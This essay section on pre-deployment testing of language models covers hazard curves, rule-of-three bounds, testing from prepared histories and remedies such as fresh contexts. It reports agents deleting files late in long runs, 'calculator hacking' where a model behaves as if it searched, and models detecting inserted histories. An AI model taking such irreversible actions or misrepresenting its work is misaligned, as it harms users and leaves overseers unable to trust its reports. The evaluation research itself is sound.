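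A clean record is also weaker evidence if developers adjusted the system until it passed. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* allows for this possibility, whereas the rule of three assumes that nobody used the test results to choose the system.

### Short tests of a system that fails late

In the example of clean and polluted conversations, a tester who saw 97.1% survive ten turns and assumed constant risk would project 75% survival at 100 turns, when the correct figure is 41%. Running more ten-turn tests would make this projection more precise but would not correct it.

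The error can be much larger. Suppose clean conversations never fail but have a 1% chance of becoming polluted at each turn, and polluted ones fail on 5% of turns, as before. A single-turn test always starts clean, so it can never fail. After 10,000 such tests, the rule of three limits the hazard to 0.03% per turn. This suggests that at least 97% of conversations will survive 100 turns, but only 46% will.

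The table shows what different tests of this system would find with a budget of 10,000 turns. The projections assume constant risk.

| Length of each test | Number of tests | Expected failures | Projected survival at 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 10,000 | 0 | at least 97% |
| 2 turns | 5,000 | 2.5 | 98% |
| 10 turns | 1,000 | 19 | 82% |
| 50 turns | 200 | 53 | 54% |
| 100 turns | 100 | 54 | 46% (the true figure) |

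Fifty-turn tests find nearly as many failures as hundred-turn tests, and their projection is only eight points too high. The polluted share has almost stopped rising by turn 50, so the later turns resemble one another. If risk levels off, testers don't have to run every test as long as a real conversation, but they do have to run each one past the point where risk levels off. They can find that point only by running some longer tests.

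*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* reports that Qwen2.5-72B completed every four-link chain but only 13% of 16-link chains. The published rates look like fractions of 15, so the following estimate assumes 15 chains of each length. That is too few for the rule of three, but the exact calculation gives a lower limit of 82% for the success rate on four links. If risk were constant, the model would complete at least 45% of the 16-link chains. Mittal warns that a reviewer who saw only the short tests would have had every reason to approve the model.

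Some dangerous situations rarely arise in short tests. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their agent runs, three-quarters of them irreversible. Many came late in long runs, when the context was filling up and the agent deleted files or freed other resources to continue.

If risk falls during a run, predictions from short tests that assume constant risk will underestimate how many long runs survive. If the hazard followed a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 and 97.1% of runs survived ten turns, 89% would survive 100, compared with 75% under constant risk. Testers would learn most from many short runs, because most failures would come early. The same ten-turn result is compatible with 41%, 75% or 89% survival at 100 turns, and only longer tests can distinguish these cases.

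### Testing the dangerous state directly

Long tests are expensive, and most of them never reach the state that causes trouble. Testers can split the problem into two parts:

P(failure) = P(reaching the state) × P(failure after reaching it)

Suppose that one run in 1,000 reaches a dangerous state and one in 100 of those runs then fails. The overall failure rate is the product of the two, or one in 100,000. If several states are dangerous, the overall rate is the sum of such products. In the example with one dangerous state, a tester who samples whole runs needs about 100,000 of them for each failure. If the tester instead writes or copies a history that is already in the dangerous state and has the model continue from there, about one test in 100 produces a failure.

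The tester still has to estimate how often ordinary runs reach the state. About ten of 10,000 ordinary runs would reach it, and about ten of 1,000 tests from prepared histories would fail. Each estimated rate would then have a typical error of 32%, and their product, the estimated failure rate per run, would have an error of about 45%. To reach the same precision with whole runs alone, the tester would need about five failures, which would take about 500,000 runs. Estimating the two rates separately takes only 11,000 runs and tests in total. If existing logs already show how often runs reach the state, the tester needs only the 1,000 prepared tests.

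Starting from a prepared state also reduces the number of tests needed when no failures occur. After 300 prepared tests without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the risk of failure in that state. If one run in 1,000 reaches the state, the upper bound on the overall risk from it is one in 100,000. Establishing the same bound with whole runs would take 300,000 runs without a failure.

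Researchers who study rare accidents use a more general version called multilevel splitting. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces it to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) describes the intermediate states as gateways to the rare event. If a failure requires passing four gateways, each with a one-in-100 chance, it happens on average once in 100 million runs, but a tester can measure each step with a few thousand runs.

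*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies the method to simulated self-driving cars. The software simulates many drives and scores how close each one comes to breaking a traffic rule. It discards the safest drives, copies the others up to the moment when they first became risky, and simulates each copy again from that point. It then repeats this with a stricter threshold.

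A tester could save a language model's context when a run first looks polluted, then resume from it many times with different random choices. For an agent, the tester would also have to save its files and the rest of its environment. The model would have produced these histories itself, so the tester wouldn't have to invent them.

The method depends on a score that detects trouble partway through a run. In several agent studies, failing runs looked much like successful ones at first, so a score based on visible behaviour might discard runs that were about to fail. Runs copied from the same history are also not independent. A thousand continuations of one polluted conversation give a good estimate of the risk in that conversation, but not in polluted conversations generally.

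### Whether prepared histories are realistic

A model may respond differently to a history somebody else wrote than to one it produced itself. OpenAI has measured this difference on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut ChatGPT conversations off after a randomly chosen user message, had a newer model write the next reply, and compared its rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release. The whole study used about 1.3 million conversations.

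To isolate the effect of borrowed histories, they had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2 and others that users had held with GPT-5.4 itself. For each kind of misbehaviour, the two rates differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Differences between the test environment and the real one mattered more. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 turns, but the rate after release was 35.2. (In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search.)

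An estimate that is off by a factor of 2.5 may be acceptable for a risk that would otherwise take hundreds of thousands of runs to measure. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and the sample was mostly ordinary conversations, not ones chosen because something had gone wrong. The researchers also simulated only one reply per conversation. They report that simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve the results in early experiments, but that doesn't show how well the method works for failures that take many turns to develop.

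Conversations with much older models gave worse but still useful predictions. The researchers repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average prediction was wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations, but some errors were much larger. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog reports that 95% of the WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

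Rewriting a history shows its effect more directly. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) rewrote the character's earlier replies in five long role-playing conversations to make them better or worse, keeping the user's messages and the plot the same. Four models then continued each version. Compared with the original histories, the better ones raised the models' average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale, and the worse ones lowered it by 0.13. *TurnWise* (2026) reports that when models continued from a weaker model's replies, their scores changed but their ranking usually did not. Prepared histories may therefore be more reliable for comparing models than for predicting how often a model will fail.

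Some models can also detect that they did not write the history. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted a model's usual preferences, such as praise for blockbuster games when it normally preferred independent ones. When asked whether somebody had inserted the text, Claude Opus 4.5 said yes in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the kind of text, and never raised a false alarm. In a separate test on conversations with replaced replies, models almost never objected unless the researchers asked.

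Testers can't assume that inserted text worked just because the model didn't flag it. When the text was a piece of reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted preference in 49% of cases, often without identifying the text as foreign. A test with planted mistakes could therefore understate the danger if the model rejects them but would have continued with mistakes of its own. Imitating the model's style may not solve this, because style mainly affected whether models recognised the text as foreign, while conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they followed it.

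The tester can check the prepared histories against the ten or so ordinary runs that reach the dangerous state by themselves. If the model's failure rate differs greatly between the two, the tester should not trust the prepared histories. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) recommends giving a model the same final message with the full history, with only the user's earlier messages, and with no history. Comparing the results would show whether the model's own earlier replies make a difference.

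### The number of possible histories

If each turn can go only two ways, there are 1,024 possible histories after ten turns and about 10^30 after 100. Real conversations have far more possibilities at every turn, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible histories.

If risk is constant, it hardly matters which histories the tests cover, because a turn in any of them is equally informative. If risk depends on the history, the dangerous histories may be a small group that the tests never include. The risk to users then depends on how likely they are to reach that group, not on how many histories it contains. If 3,000 conversations drawn at random from real use, at their real length, contain no failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.1% on the share of conversations that fail. This limit is the same whether there are a thousand possible histories or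 10^30. The precision of an opinion poll likewise depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the country.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to decide when a developer can stop testing. The method estimates the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure not seen in any earlier session. The classic estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If 1,000 sessions have produced 12 kinds of failure, five of them only once, the estimated chance is about 0.5%.

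A developer who recalculates such a figure after every session and stops testing as soon as it looks low enough will sometimes stop because of a lucky streak. Li, Hays and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it. Each session can be a whole agent run, so the method doesn't assume a constant hazard within the run. It requires that the tests resemble real use, or that the developer knows how they differ.

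The number of possible histories matters again when someone searches for a dangerous one. An attacker who knows what to type can easily reach a history that only one ordinary user in ten million would reach. Rare histories also matter when a service is very widely used. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a test of one million has about a 10% chance of including it, but a service with 100 million conversations a day will produce about ten such failures daily. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, though this can't reveal dangers that never appeared in past conversations.

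Testing with prepared histories is practical only if testers can sort the huge number of possible histories into a few groups, with similar risks within each group. The two-state example has two groups, clean and polluted. If the risk in a real conversation depended on the exact wording of every earlier message, testers would learn little about one history by testing another.

### Which remedies work under each view

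If risk is constant, the only way to reduce failures is to lower that risk, by using a better model or catching more errors at each step. If risk comes from pollution, preventing or removing the pollution can reduce failures more. The table compares the original two-state example with a constant hazard of 0.88% per turn, which gives the same 41% survival at 100 turns.

| Change | Survival at 100 turns if risk is constant | Survival at 100 turns in the two-state example |
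|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 41% |
| Half the chance of failure on every turn | 64% | 53% |
| Half the chance of failure and half the chance of pollution | 64% | 70% |
| A fresh context every ten turns | 41% | 75% |
| A check that repairs pollution half the time on each turn | 41% | 83% |

The 75% in the fourth row matches the figure the tester wrongly projected from ten-turn tests. If the conversation starts fresh after every tenth turn, a hundred turns amount to ten short conversations, so short tests do predict the result. If risk falls during a run, as in the Weibull example, fresh starts would instead lower survival from 89% to 75%.

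A fresh context also has to contain whatever the model still needs. The model, the user or a piece of software usually writes a summary for it, and that summary may carry over an old mistake or introduce a new one. In the two-state example, survival is 53% if one summary in ten leaves the new context polluted, and fresh starts stop being worthwhile at about one in six. Dropping old turns without a summary can be worse, as in the experiments where models lost work they needed later.

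Restarting an agent from a saved state can also make it repeat actions it has already taken, including payments, according to work cited by Wang and colleagues. Testers should therefore check a restarted agent's effects on the outside world as well as whether it finishes the task.

Restating the instructions takes less work than starting again but leaves the old context in place. In the experiments that gave models their instructions one piece at a time, restating everything at the end recovered about half of the lost performance for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Reminders of a persona also helped, but only briefly.

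Software could instead remove only the harmful replies. In replays by Li, Li and colleagues, 48.4% of the selected failures on tasks marked right or wrong had at least one earlier reply whose replacement led to a correct answer. But the researchers found those replies by trying each one and scoring the result, which a live system can't do unless it can already check the answer.

Checks on intermediate results can help under either view. If risk is constant, a check that catches half of all errors before they do damage halves the hazard, as in the table's second row. If risk comes from pollution, the same check also protects later turns. In Wang and colleagues' 95 failed agent runs, the measures that could have detected most of the faults included an independent judge that reads evidence the agents ignored, requirements fixed before the work starts, and a comparison of the agent's beliefs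 with its surroundings. This is a judgement, because nobody reran the tasks with the measures in place.
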